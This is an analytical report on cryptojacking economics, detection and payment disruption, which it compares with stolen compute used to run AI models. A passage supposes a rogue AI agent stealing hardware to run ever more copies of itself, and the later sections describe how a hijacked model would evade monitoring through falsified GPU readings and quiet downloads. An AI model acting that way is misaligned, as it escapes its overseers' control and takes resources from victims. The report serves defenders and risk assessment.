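(stolen hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × coins issued per day × price per coin

Since mid-2022, Monero has paid miners 0.6 XMR per block, or about 432 XMR a day, plus small transaction fees. *Monero's Delisting Nightmare Continues* (Belov, 2026) reports that the price fell from $525 to $447 in less than five hours on 26 November 2026, after the exchange KuCoin announced it would stop trading Monero. At $447, the world's Monero miners together earn about $193,000 a day, or $70 million a year.

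Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil estimated in 2019 that malware had mined 4.4% of all Monero up to that time. Its share of the network's hash rate in June 2018 was similar, at about 4%. If malware still mined 4.4% of Monero, it would earn about $3.1 million a year, or $8,500 a day. That is far too little to move the price, since KuCoin's main Monero market alone traded $62.6 million in 24 hours. Thieves have to accept the market price, which varies a great deal. wallstreetONLINE's *Monero Prognose im Juli 2026 nach dem FCMP++-Upgrade* (2026) gives a high of $798 in January 2026 and a price of about $332 on 8 July.

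The number of coins miners receive per block has changed even more than the price. In mid-2018 Coinhive received 1,271 XMR for about 240 blocks, or 5.3 XMR per block, almost nine times today's reward. The table applies the 4.4% share to different dates, using the mid-2018 reward for both 2018 dates.

| Date | XMR issued per day | Price | All miners' income per day | 4.4% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
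| January 2018, typical price | About 3,850 | $400 | $1.5 million | $68,000 |
| Mid-2018 | About 3,850 | $120 | $460,000 | $20,000 |
| January 2026, peak | 432 | $798 | $345,000 | $15,000 |
| 8 July 2026 | 432 | $332 | $143,000 | $6,300 |
| 26 November 2026, after the fall | 432 | $447 | $193,000 | $8,500 |

At its 2026 peak, Monero cost about twice as much as it typically did in January 2018, but miners were competing for less than a quarter as much money. Anyone who looks only at the price will overestimate how attractive mining is to thieves today.

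### Why thieves keep mining when honest miners stop

The desktop processor from the first section earned 48 cents a day in June 2026, when Monero cost about $330 a coin, and used 29 cents' worth of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the network's hash rate stayed the same, mining would cover the electricity bill only while Monero cost more than about $200. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the break-even price would be about $600, so most owners paying that rate would have no reason to mine.

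A cryptojacker earns something at any coin price. The thief spends money or effort mainly on breaking in, before the miner starts running. The software is cheap, and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found an online service that built customised miners for $13. A fall in the coin price can therefore discourage new break-ins without giving anyone a reason to switch off miners already running, unless a botnet costs more to maintain than it earns.

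Thieves also benefit when honest miners leave. If the price halves and a third of the network's hash rate drops out, each remaining machine's share grows by half, so a thief's income falls by only a quarter. When the price rises, honest miners buy more machines and take some of the thieves' gain.

In the long run, this competition ties a thief's income to the costs of the most efficient honest miners. The Antminer X9 uses about $6 worth of electricity a day at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and at June's price and hash rate it would earn nearly $25 a day. If people kept adding such machines until the income just covered the electricity, the network would grow to about four times its June size, and the desktop processor would earn 12 cents a day instead of 48. Growth would actually stop earlier, because buyers also have to recover the cost of the machine. But thieves' income can still fall when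 honest miners add better hardware, even if the coin's price doesn't change.

### How thieves dilute one another

When thieves control only a few per cent of the network's mining power, they barely reduce each other's earnings. If they started with 4.4% and doubled their machines, their share would rise to 8.4%, and each machine would earn about 4% less.

The machines in a large botnet would reduce each other's earnings. If a botnet had 526,000 machines, the number Proofpoint counted for Smominru, and each mined at full speed on a fast desktop processor, it would supply 64% of the total hash rate after joining the network of June 2026. At $447 a coin, it would earn about $123,000 a day, or 23 cents per machine. A single desktop that joined the network alone would earn 65 cents a day.

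A second botnet of the same size would raise the thieves' combined income to only about $150,000 a day. Each operator would get $75,000, so the newcomer would take $48,000 from the first operator and most of the rest from honest miners. However many more botnets joined, their combined income could never exceed $193,000 a day. The coin's price would probably also fall, because anyone who controls more than half of a network's hash rate can reverse their own recent payments, which would give owners of the coin good reason to sell.

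### Which machines an algorithm makes worth stealing

The formula compares hash rates for one algorithm, so a machine useful for mining one currency may earn nothing from another. Specialised chips, for example, pushed ordinary computers out of Bitcoin mining. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite a study from 2014, when desktop mining could still be profitable, which found that malware had mined at least 4,500 bitcoins, then worth about $3.2 million. Their own study, in 2019, found almost no income from malware mining bitcoin.

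Criminals quickly moved to Monero. Among the malware files with a readable wallet, the researchers dated 223 Bitcoin miners and 281 Monero miners to 2014, the year Monero appeared. By 2017 there were 3,800 for Bitcoin and 31,000 for Monero. Four of the Monero miners first appeared in 2012 and 2013, before the currency existed. Their operators had presumably infected computers for some other purpose and later sent those computers new software.

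Monero's developers then changed the CryptoNight algorithm three times, on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019, to keep specialised chips out. An honest miner only had to install an update, but a botnet's operator had to update every infected machine, and a criminal who had paid someone else to install mining software had to pay again. Machines that missed the update kept calculating, but the mining pool rejected their results, so the thief earned nothing from them while the victim's processor worked as hard as before.

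Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that about 72% of campaigns had stopped after the first change to the mining algorithm, 89% after the second and 96% after the third. They conclude that changing the algorithm might be an effective countermeasure, though nobody had intended it as one. The table shows the campaigns that continued.

| Monero mined in total | Campaigns | Active after April 2018 | After October 2018 | After March 2019 |
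|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 XMR | 15 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 XMR | 53 | 49.1% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 XMR | 154 | 57.8% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| Under 100 XMR | 2,013 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| All | 2,235 | 27.6% | 10.7% | 3.5% |

These percentages exaggerate the effect because they are shares of all the campaigns ever seen, including those that had ended before the first change. Tracking only the campaigns that were still active is more informative. About 615 were active after April 2018, 240 after October 2018 and 79 after March 2019. So at least 61% of the 615 stopped within about six months, and at least 67% of the remaining 240 stopped within about five more.

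Even those losses had more than one cause. Most small campaigns lasted less than a year anyway, although the algorithm changes may partly explain that. Monero's price was also falling for most of this time. The last figure may also be too high, because the researchers finished collecting data only weeks after the March change and some operators may have needed longer to update.

Operators who maintained their botnets could keep mining after an algorithm change. The researchers traced one campaign, USA-138, to more than 13,000 internet addresses still mining after the April change, and it continued to receive payments after the October change. Of the campaigns that started in 2018, 21 mined more than 100 XMR, and 12 of those were still active in April 2019. An algorithm change can help such operators, because it removes the specialised chips and neglected botnets competing with them. Pastrana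 and Suarez-Tangil suggest changing the algorithm more often and designing the changes to hinder botnets as well as chips.

Monero, by contrast, adopted the RandomX mining algorithm in November 2019 and ended its half-yearly changes. RandomX suited thieves who had only office computers and servers, and botnet operators no longer had to update their miners regularly. A miner installed in December 2019 could still be producing valid hashes seven years later if its pool was still running. If Monero switches to the second version of RandomX that its developers are working on, every operator will have to update again.

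Ethereum's decision to end mining in September 2022 mattered far more to thieves who used graphics processors (GPUs). Ethereum had been paying miners about 13,000 Ether a day, worth roughly $20 million at that month's prices, or about a hundred times what Monero pays now. Afterward, GPU owners could mine only much smaller currencies, where they diluted one another's earnings. Even so, the hijackers Microsoft described in 2023 still preferred cloud machines with GPUs. Most mining malware had never depended on Ethereum, though. In the 2019 study, 132 campaigns mined it, compared with about 2,400 that mined Monero.

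### Does theft follow the price?

The boom of 2017 and early 2018 fits the idea that high prices attract thieves. Monero rose from about $14 to $350 during 2017, and the number of newly seen Monero-mining files rose from 8,700 in 2016 to 31,000 in 2017. About 1,060 of the 2,235 campaigns began in 2018, but only about 615 campaigns of any age were active after 6 April, so at least 440 started and stopped within little more than three months, around and just after the January peak. Coinhive blamed the fall in Monero's price when it closed a year later.

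The file counts are a rough measure, however. The researchers dated only 6,200 Monero-mining files to 2018, but they couldn't retrieve dates for another 14,000, so the number may not have fallen as far as it seems. The number of Bitcoin-mining files also rose eightfold in 2017, when an ordinary computer couldn't realistically earn anything by mining Bitcoin directly. Some criminals may have used services that pay miners of other coins in Bitcoin, and others may have been carried away by news about cryptocurrency prices.

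For later years, the best-known series comes from SonicWall, which sells firewalls mainly to smaller businesses and counts "hits", the number of times a detection rule is triggered. Wolff's *Latest Threat Intelligence Navigates the Relentless Surge in Cybercrime* reports that cryptojacking hits first passed 100 million a year in 2022, then rose 659% to 1.1 billion in 2023. SonicWall's *2024 Mid-Year Cyber Threat Report* (2024) then reported a 60% drop.

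| Period | Monero's price | Detected mining |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Rose from under $1 to about $14 | 8,700 new malware files |
| 2017 | Rose to about $350 | 31,000 new malware files |
| 2018 | Fell from nearly $500 in early January to about $50 in December | 6,200 new malware files, and perhaps some of the 14,000 undated ones |
| 2022 | About $200 in April and $150 in the autumn | About 145 million hits |
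| 2023 | Around $150 for most of the year | 1.1 billion hits |
| First half of 2024 | Fell after the exchange Binance announced in February that it would drop Monero, then recovered | Down 60% on a year earlier |

The jump in 2023 can't be due to the coin's price, which was about the same as in late 2022, or to graphics processors, because Ethereum mining had already ended. The price fell for a time in the first half of 2024, but by much less than 60%.

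The jump in detections also looks too large to reflect an equal rise in mining. If thieves had held 4.4% of the network and then multiplied their machines by 7.6, they would have taken about 26% of all new coins, and each machine would have earned 22% less. Detections more likely grew much faster than stolen hash rate.

In 2024 SonicWall switched from counting hits to counting "ticks", the hours in which a firewall recorded at least one hit, because the number of hits depends partly on how the company writes the detection rule. SonicWall's *2026 Cyber Protect Report* (2026) shows that hits on internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers rose by 11% in 2025 while ticks fell by 4.9%. A single rule produced billions of that year's detections. The 2023 record counted hits and the 60% drop presumably counted ticks, so the two figures can't be combined to estimate that about 440 million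 attacks remained.

Regional figures are another reason to doubt that coin prices determined the number of attacks, since a coin is worth the same everywhere. In India, hits fell from 4.03 million in 2022 to 2.69 million in 2023, according to CIO&Leader's *SonicWall Threat Data Exposes Depths of Cyberattacks*, while the global count rose sharply. In the first half of 2024, India's count rose by 409% while the global count fell, and SonicWall (2025) put India's full-year increase at 141%. Industries differed just as much. Hits on retailers fell by 72% in 2023, whereas SonicWall (2023) reported 320 times as many attacks on schools and universities in the first half of that year.

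SonicWall suggests that cryptojacking surged in 2023 because arrests, sanctions and victims who refused to pay had made ransomware less attractive, so criminals turned to cheaper and less risky crimes. This explanation doesn't involve the coin price. It fits SonicWall's worldwide counts, which show ransomware attempts falling by 36% that year. It also fits the counts for India, where ransomware rose by 10% and cryptojacking fell by a third. But Wolff also notes that ransomware payments passed $1 billion for the first time in 2023. At $150 a coin, everyone mining Monero, legitimately or not, would have earned a combined total of about $24 million that year. Mining could have given former ransomware gangs some extra income, but it could not have replaced their income from ransomware.

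New opportunities to break in probably explain more of the short-term swings. In March 2024 attackers began exploiting flaws in TeamCity, a tool for building and testing software, and some of them installed Monero miners. They tried the flaws on 16% of SonicWall's customers, and 83% of the attempts came in that first month. In the same half-year, SonicWall recorded far less cryptojacking overall. Once criminals can break into thousands of machines automatically, mining takes little more than installing the software, whether a coin is worth $150 or $400.

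SonicWall now gives cryptojacking much less attention than it did, so it is hard to tell whether Monero's recent price rise led to more of it. Monero had reached $347 by November 2025, but neither SonicWall's *Threat Actors Are Moving Faster Than Ever* (2025) nor the headline counts in its 2026 report include cryptojacking. SonicWall advertised an earlier 659% increase, so it would probably have mentioned another one. If there was no new boom, the reason may be that miners now receive fewer coins. At $347, all Monero miners together earned about $150,000 a day, a tenth of what they had earned in January 2018.

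### What limits stolen inference instead

A language model on a stolen machine produces just as many tokens when a thousand other thieves are running models on other machines, whereas cryptocurrency miners divide a fixed reward. The output is worth whatever its user can do with it, so a fall in the price of Monero doesn't change its value.

Mining rewards are small compared with the cost of renting AI hardware. Monero pays all its miners a total of $193,000 a day, which would rent about 2,000 H200s at the $4 an hour assumed earlier. The 4.4% assumed to go to malware would rent 88. A thief who kept 100 hijacked H200s busy would therefore be using computing worth more, at rental prices, than the entire income of mining malware.

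A thief who could have bought inference saves at most its market price by stealing it, so stolen inference becomes less valuable to that thief as AI companies cut their prices. It can be worth more to someone who can't buy it, such as a user whom the companies have banned, or an AI agent with no money or legal identity.

If many thieves sell access to stolen compute to the same buyers, they will drive down the price, much as additional miners reduce one another's share of new coins. Some uses of stolen compute also become less profitable as more thieves adopt them. Fraudsters can use it to write more messages, for example, but they compete for a limited number of people to deceive. The number of buyers and potential victims can grow, unlike Monero's daily issue of coins.

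How much computing power a rogue agent would want is conjecture. An agent that stole it to finish one job would have no use for it afterwards. If the agent ran many copies of itself on a larger project, they would eventually start repeating each other's work or waiting for results, and further copies would add little. Each additional machine would also increase the risk of discovery. But an agent that valued having more copies of itself running, whatever they produced, would never have enough. How much it could get would then depend on the supply of suitable hardware.

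The two kinds of theft could also affect each other. If coin prices fell, hijacked machines would earn less from mining, and botnet operators might offer them more cheaply to people who wanted to run models. Machines with graphics processors are the most likely to be offered, because these processors lost their most profitable mining use in 2022 and are the most useful for inference.

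## How hidden miners were found, and how long they lasted

A stolen machine's hourly earnings depend on the coin's price and the mining algorithm, and its total earnings also depend on how long the miner runs before somebody notices. Owners and security companies find miners mainly by noticing a busy processor, traffic to a mining pool, files from known mining programs, new machines that nobody ordered, or an unusually high bill.

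### What gives a miner away

Every miner uses a processor, so monitoring processor load can catch previously unknown miners. This works less well on miners that run slowly. *SoK* examined 6,269 mining scripts from websites and found that 1,384 (22%) left the processor idle 90% of the time. Scripts with that setting would barely have reached the 10% threshold that Musch and colleagues used. Games and graphics rendering also keep a processor busy, so they cause false alarms. Most researchers therefore combine load with other measurements, such as memory use.

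Monitoring processor load across a whole company is also a burden. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019) points out that someone has to install and maintain the monitoring software on every computer, and that the software raises privacy concerns and uses processing power itself.

An intruder who controls a machine may also be able to falsify what its monitoring software reports. SANSAR, a mining toolkit that Elastic Security Labs observed in late October 2026, falsifies readings of GPU activity, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026). An owner relying on those readings would think the GPUs were idle. Cloud providers can take some measurements from outside the rented machine. For example, MineGuard, a research tool that Musch and colleagues mention, looks for mining from the hypervisor, the software that runs a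 provider's virtual machines.

Pool traffic is more specific to mining. A network's owner can block the addresses of known pools or look for mining messages. Miners can avoid these address blocks by using proxies or alternative domain names. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found alternative domain names in only 1.1% of mining campaigns, but in four of the 15 that mined over 10,000 XMR. Browser blocklists had the same weakness and missed most of the mining sites that Rüth and colleagues found.

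Encryption hides the messages but not their size and timing. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the packets in mining traffic were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10% in ordinary traffic. In the June 2026 case of the hijacked AI gateway, the miner used an encrypted web connection that would have looked ordinary by itself, but Arribas Lopez explains that the destination, the number of connections and the lack of similar activity exposed it. Detectors that rely on traffic patterns can mistake other regular traffic for mining. They also can't distinguish mining the owner allowed from mining the owner didn't, which matters at a university where researchers run miners for experiments.

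Antivirus software easily recognises known mining programs, and many thieves use standard ones. It misses new or disguised versions, and it often flags standard programs that people have installed to mine for themselves.

Nobody has a good figure for how many miners antivirus software recognises. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite a comparison in which VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, detected 99.94% of the threats in a large malware collection. An ordinary computer has only one such product, and the collection contained only files that someone had already identified as threats. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's own study also relied on antivirus products to identify malware, so it could miss files that no product recognised. They suspected that some of the richest campaigns had such files, and took the campaigns that lasted over four years as evidence that antivirus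 companies were not dealing with the problem.

People sometimes notice malware that security software misses. Sandfly Security's *Linux Stealth Rootkit Malware with EDR Evasion* (2021) describes a customer who asked for help because a machine was behaving strangely. The machine contained malware, apparently meant for mining, that had evaded a leading security product.

New machines in unfamiliar regions or a sudden request for a larger quota can reveal a hijacked cloud account before any mining starts. A legitimate product launch can look the same, and this signal misses miners on machines the customer already rents. Alerts about powerful accounts can also miss miners. *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a mining group that avoided these alerts by posing as ordinary users with few privileges.

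A cloud bill reveals any new machines a thief starts, however well the mining software is hidden, but it may arrive weeks later, and a growing business may mistake the increase for its own usage. The bill doesn't reveal mining on a machine that has a fixed price. On an office computer, mining uses 29 cents' worth of electricity a day, which is too little to notice in the building's total.

Cloud providers combine several of these signals, and AWS's detection service caught the fast-moving campaign of November 2025. But providers describe only the attacks they caught, and calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the ones they missed.

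### Scores from the laboratory

Researchers can calculate detection rates in a laboratory, where they know which programs are mining. *SoK* reviewed 27 studies that proposed detectors, and most reported scores were close to 100%. The table gives examples from that review, followed by the newer detector from Shi and colleagues.

| What the detector measured | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, memory, disk and network use | Five ordinary applications and one Coinhive miner | 87% immediately, 99% after 11 seconds |
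| Event counters inside the processor | 100 mining websites and 320 others, set up by hand | 98% of miners found |
| How scripts run in a web page | Sites from the Alexa list | 97.9% of miners found, 1.1% false alarms |
| Processor and memory use | 40 browser miners and 10 mining programs | 81% of miners found |
| Packet sizes and timing | Three mining programs and three ordinary applications | 80% to 84% of miners found, about 1% false alarms |
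| Packet sizes and timing (Shi and colleagues) | 766,001 packets from mining and 803,334 from other traffic | 99% of mining traffic found, 99% of alarms correct |

Several of these tests were very small. A detector that can distinguish one Coinhive miner from five applications may miss other miners or mistake other applications for miners. CapJack, the first detector in the table, scored 97% on AWS machines but only 89% in another test, apparently on a different type of machine from the one used in training.

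Larger tests can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues recorded most of the mining traffic on their own network but took the ordinary traffic from a public collection made in 2017, so their detector may have learned some differences between the networks that are unrelated to mining.

*SoK* adds that only five of the studies gave the date of their data, although mining sites change their scripts often and many stopped mining when Coinhive closed. Most also didn't report whether their detector worked in real time or on stored samples, which can change the result.

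### Why 99% in a test is not 99% in use

Suppose a detector finds 99% of mining websites and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a test with 1,000 sites of each kind, it would raise 990 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct.

If the detector scanned a million popular websites and one in 500 were mining, as Musch and colleagues found in 2018, it would find 1,980 of the 2,000 mining sites. It would also raise false alarms on 1% of the other 998,000, which is 9,980 sites. Only about one alarm in six would be correct, even though the detector worked as well as it did in the test. Accuracy, the share of all sites classified correctly, is even less informative, because a program that declared every site clean would be 99.8% accurate and find no miners.

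This example assumes that the detector still finds 99% of miners outside the laboratory. Shi and colleagues tested that by capturing six hours of encrypted traffic on a campus network. Of the 28,074 connections, 150 belonged to miners whose pools the researchers already knew. A sensitive setting that had found 99% of mining traffic in the earlier test found 132 of the 150, or 88%. It also raised false alarms on 3.85% of the ordinary connections. That is about 1,075 false alarms, or about eight for every mining connection it found.

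The researchers then checked each suspicious address by contacting it as if they were miners. Pools usually reply in a recognisable way, and 147 of the 149 known pool addresses tested did so. The other two belonged to browser-mining services that apparently answered only registered customers, a restriction other pools could also adopt. The check removed every false alarm in the campus test, but it could not find the 18 mining connections that the detector had missed.

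### How long miners stayed

The most detailed figures on how long individual machines stayed infected come from Vollgar, a botnet that mined on servers running Microsoft's database software. The security company Guardicore found that more than 60% of the servers stayed infected for two days or less and almost 20% for over a week, according to Packet Storm's *A Crypto Mining Botnet Has Been Hijacking MSSQL Servers*. Guardicore thought the longer infections occurred on servers where the malware had evaded the security software or where none was installed.

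The minority of long infections probably did most of the mining. If, for example, 60% of infections lasted one day, 20% lasted four days and 20% lasted thirty, the thirty-day infections would account for about 80% of the total mining time. The typical duration of a day or two is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a thief gets.

The other evidence measures quite different things.

| Where the miner ran | What was timed | Duration |
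|---|---|---|
| Visitors' browsers | A visit to a mining page | 24 seconds to about 3 minutes on average |
| Websites | Coinhive's script left in pages | Still on over 7,000 sites six months after Coinhive closed |
| MikroTik routers | Time until someone patched the router | Half within 18 days |
| Database servers | A Vollgar infection | Over 60% up to two days, almost 20% over a week |
| Hijacked Azure accounts, 2025 | Time the intruder kept each machine | A few hours to two days |
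| Malware campaigns | The operator's whole campaign | At least four years for eight of the 15 largest |

Varlioglu and colleagues note that more than 30,000 sites had contained Coinhive's script in November 2017, so most had since removed it. Some of the remaining owners may have installed the script themselves and forgotten about it, rather than failed to notice an intruder.

The largest gap in the table is for office computers. The reports on the Windows botnets give the number of infections and the income, but not how long a single computer typically stayed infected. Removing a miner doesn't necessarily end the theft. Vollgar reinfected 10% of its victims, and Smominru reinfected a larger share.

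Measurements of dwell time, the time between a compromise and its discovery or removal, are also biased, because only infections that have ended have a complete duration. Suppose a worm infects 100 computers. The owners of 60 find it after two days, and the other 40 are still mining a year later. A security company that studied only the discovered cases would report an average of two days, but the average for all 100 would be 147 days and still rising. Miners that slow a computer down are also more likely to be discovered, so they are probably overrepresented in published cases.

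Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it by including those patients in the calculation. Doing the same for hidden miners requires a list of every infected machine. A botnet's seized command server could provide one, because it has records of machines whose owners never noticed the infection. Mining pool payments also include income from undiscovered machines, but they show only how long the whole campaign lasted. An operator who loses every machine within two days can still be paid for years by continually capturing new ones.

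### Mining slowly or quickly

A miner that runs at a tenth of full speed has to last ten times as long to earn the same amount. At June 2026 prices, the desktop processor from the first section would earn 96 cents in two days at full speed, or in 20 days at a tenth of that speed.

If the risk of discovery were proportional to speed and were the only risk, both miners would earn the same on average. But owners also patch, replace and switch off computers, and rival miners delete each other. A slow miner is exposed to these risks for longer. Suppose the daily risk of discovery is 50% at full speed and 5% at a tenth of it, and other causes add 5 percentage points for each miner. The fast miner then earns about 87 cents on average before it stops, and the slow one about 48 cents.

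Mining slowly is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of discovery by much more than it reduces income. This can happen on an office computer whose user notices a miner only when other programs become slow, or on a server whose alarm goes off above a fixed load. On a hijacked cloud account, the new machines and their cost attract attention even if their processors are nearly idle, so the thief gains little by mining slowly. This fits the cases described earlier, in which hijackers started as many machines as they could within minutes or hours.

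Criminals faced a similar trade-off in choosing how many machines to use. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found criminals on underground forums who recommended botnets of fewer than 2,000 machines as a good compromise between income and a long life, because mining pools might ban a wallet if too many machines used it.

### What would give a stolen language model away

An intruder who ran a language model on a hijacked machine would leave different traces from a hidden miner. The studies of hidden miners didn't test detectors on hijacked machines running language models, so the comparison below is based on how the two workloads run.

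| Signal | Mining Monero | Running a large open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Processor load | Long periods of heavy use, unless the thief limits it | Heavy GPU use, which is normal on an AI server |
| Memory | About 2.2 GB | Hundreds of gigabytes of GPU memory, even between requests |
| Network | Regular messages to a pool | No pool; a very large download, then mostly text |
| Program files | Mining software that antivirus products often flag | The same software that legitimate users run |
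| New cloud machines | Almost any type | Machines with several GPUs, which often need a special quota |
| Cloud bill | Depends on how many machines the thief starts | About $770 a day for eight H200s at $4 an hour each |

A stolen model doesn't need to report to anything like a mining pool, so investigators would lose the most specific signal they had for finding hidden miners. Shi and colleagues could confirm suspected mining because pools respond in a standard way. An AI agent would still contact websites and online accounts as it worked, but those connections would vary with the task and could look like anyone else's.

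A large AI model's weights are much harder to hide than a mining program. The compressed weights of Kimi K3 are about 400,000 times as large as the file that brought the miner to the AI gateway, and would take more than three hours to download at a gigabit per second. That download would stand out on a server that normally handles payroll. It might not stand out at an AI company, where staff download models all the time. The intruder might also find a suitable model already installed there.

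Running slowly would also hide a model less well than it hides a miner. A slow miner leaves most of the machine free for its owner. A model that answers one question an hour still fills the GPUs' memory with its weights, unless the intruder unloads them after each answer and waits for them to reload before the next. With the memory full, the owner's programs may fail to start, which gives someone a reason to investigate.

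Accelerators are expensive, so their owners have good reason to monitor their use, but some evidently don't watch their AI systems closely. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes a botnet found mostly on servers running AI tools such as LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, and Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Many of those servers may have had no powerful GPUs, since a gateway doesn't need any. SANSAR is more worrying in this respect, because its operators got in through an exposed Ray cluster and used the GPUs they found there.

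Attackers can also crash monitoring software. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026, hundreds of exposed GPU servers had a flaw that let outsiders crash NVIDIA's. A crash would leave a gap in the records, whereas falsified readings look normal. Software that hid a miner's use of GPUs could presumably also hide a language model's. The owner would then have to rely on measurements from outside the server, such as its electricity consumption, or on complaints from staff whose jobs won't run. A thief who had stolen only a key to a hosted model would leave no trace on the victim's hardware, so any evidence would be in the provider's logs and the bill.

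## Where mining income could be cut off, and what changes when computing is used directly

Cutting off the payments could make a whole botnet worthless at once, since thousands of infected computers may earn money for only a few wallets, while finding a miner frees only one victim's machines at a time. The thief's income has to pass through a mining pool, a wallet, an exchange and usually a bank before the thief can spend it, and some of these can refuse to handle it.

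### Spammers and their banks

The idea of attacking criminals' payments instead of their machines comes from research on spam. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed up their own 2011 finding that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of spam emails. A seller who lost a web address could replace it within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank could take weeks, and the seller might forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months.

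Brand owners then tested this by buying counterfeit goods from the sites and reporting the sales to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and could fine it. Microsoft began making such complaints in November 2011. On 20 November one seller of counterfeit software told its advertisers that its bank had frozen its accounts. Savage (2013), a co-author of *Priceless*, reported that 90% of these sales programmes shut down and that new ones soon did too. Online pharmacies were better established and faced less persistent complaints. Some still closed, while others completed fewer orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

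Few banks would serve these sellers, and the card networks could punish the ones that did. Cryptojackers also relied on very few mining pools. Three pools paid out about 91% of the Monero that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced to malware. Unlike these banks, however, a pool requires only a wallet address from a new customer, and no card network can fine it.

### What happened when pools banned wallets

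MineXMR, one of those three pools, banned the Smominru botnet's wallet in January 2018. Proofpoint lists the old wallet as in use until 13 January and says the operators switched to a new one about a day later. Smominru lost a third of its hash rate, but this may have been because Proofpoint set up a sinkhole at the same time, so the ban itself may have cost the operators almost no income.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported wallets to the largest pools in September 2018. In October, MineXMR banned two wallets belonging to Freebuf, the highest-earning campaign in their study, and its operators moved to a pool they had used before. Freebuf's payments then fell considerably, but Monero also changed its mining algorithm that month, so the drop can't be attributed to the ban alone. MineXMR also banned a wallet belonging to USA-138, another large campaign, whose operators went back to an earlier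 pool.

Some pools refused to ban anyone. MineXMR was unusually cooperative, but it blocked only wallets with many connections, and a thief could avoid a block by sending all the machines' work through a few proxies. On underground forums, criminals exchanged the names of "friendly" pools and offered private ones that promised not to ban botnets. About half of the campaigns had used more than one pool anyway. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil concluded that reporting wallets was ineffective and called for laws to regulate pools.

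Regulation would mainly affect small operators, because a large botnet can mine without a pool. A botnet computing 3.3 million hashes a second and mining alone on the June 2026 network would find a block about every two and a half days.

In 2025, Dahan disrupted criminal mining campaigns without asking pools for help. Pools automatically penalise accounts that behave abusively, and Dahan found ways to trigger those penalties against the criminals. In one campaign that had been mining for six years, the main proxy's hash rate fell from 3.3 million hashes a second to zero. The campaign's projected annual income fell by 76%, from almost $50,000 to $12,000. Another campaign, with about the computing power of one fast desktop, also stopped mining but recovered as soon as Dahan stopped interfering.

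These are the best reported results against mining payments, but they may not last, because such bans are usually temporary. Dahan gives no later figures for the larger campaign. He expects that honest miners affected by the same technique could recover quickly by changing a setting, while a botnet's operator would have to change every infected machine. Less skilled criminals might well give up instead.

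Mining income could also be cut off at the connection between miner and pool. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Risky Bulletin* that, from 20 November 2026, an unknown attacker diverted the work of Bitcoin miners around the world by announcing false internet routes to their pools, and collected the rewards. This attack works only on miners that use an older, unencrypted protocol. An internet provider could block cryptojackers' traffic at the same point if it could recognise it despite proxies and encryption.

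### Why delisting Monero doesn't stop thieves from selling it

Nobody can close a Monero wallet, because no company issues one. An exchange can refuse to trade Monero, but it would have to refuse everyone's coins, because Monero's ledger prevents it from distinguishing a thief's coins from an honest miner's.

Many exchanges have dropped or restricted Monero. *Monero in 2025*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, lists Binance, Coinbase, Kraken and OKX among them and mentions reports of 73 delistings in 2025. KuCoin will close its four Monero markets on 30 November 2026 and stop Monero withdrawals on 31 December, according to EconoTimes' *Four Monero Spot Pairs Face KuCoin Delisting on Nov. 30* (2026). From 10 July 2027, a European Union regulation will bar banks and cryptocurrency companies from keeping accounts that hide transactions, including through "anonymity-enhancing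 coins". The regulation applies to accounts at companies, so it won't stop anyone from mining Monero into their own wallet.

The evidence on what delistings achieve is mixed. TRM Labs found that people used Monero more in 2024 and 2025 than in 2020 and early 2021, although trading had shifted to offshore and less strictly regulated exchanges. Nearly half of the darknet markets (hidden sites that sell mostly illegal goods) launched in 2025 accepted only Monero. But Eric Jardine of Chainalysis, another tracing company, says in CoinDesk's *It's Back to Bitcoin for Darknet Markets After Monero's Binance Delisting* that bitcoin payments to these markets rose significantly after the major delistings. They could both be right, because Jardine was describing the amount of money paid, while TRM Labs counted new markets, some of which may be tiny.

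Delistings also hinder buyers more than miners, because a darknet customer has to obtain Monero somewhere, whereas a cryptojacker receives it from the network and only has to sell or spend it. If malware still mines 4.4% of new coins, thieves have only about $8,500 worth to sell each day. An exchange with a hundredth of the trading volume of KuCoin's main Monero market could absorb all of it, since the sales would make up just over 1% of that smaller exchange's daily volume. Thieves can also spend the coins on darknet markets without selling them first.

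The price fall hurts them more. Monero lost 15% of its value within hours of KuCoin's announcement, and every cryptojacker's income in dollars fell by the same proportion. Honest miners' income fell just as much, and some of them, unlike cryptojackers, also have to pay for electricity.

Banks come last in the chain of payments and have the least information about where the money came from. A transfer from an exchange looks the same to a bank whether the customer mined the coins on a home computer or on someone else's server. Courts can take the money after a conviction, as they did with Charles Parks's $500,000, but only once someone has identified the thief.

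These measures have cut off income to particular botnets, sometimes most of it, but they have not disrupted cryptojacking as a whole the way card networks disrupted the sale of counterfeit software. No one has shown that pool bans or delistings reduced the total amount of mining malware. The measures failed mostly because thieves could easily replace what they lost.

### When the thief keeps the computing

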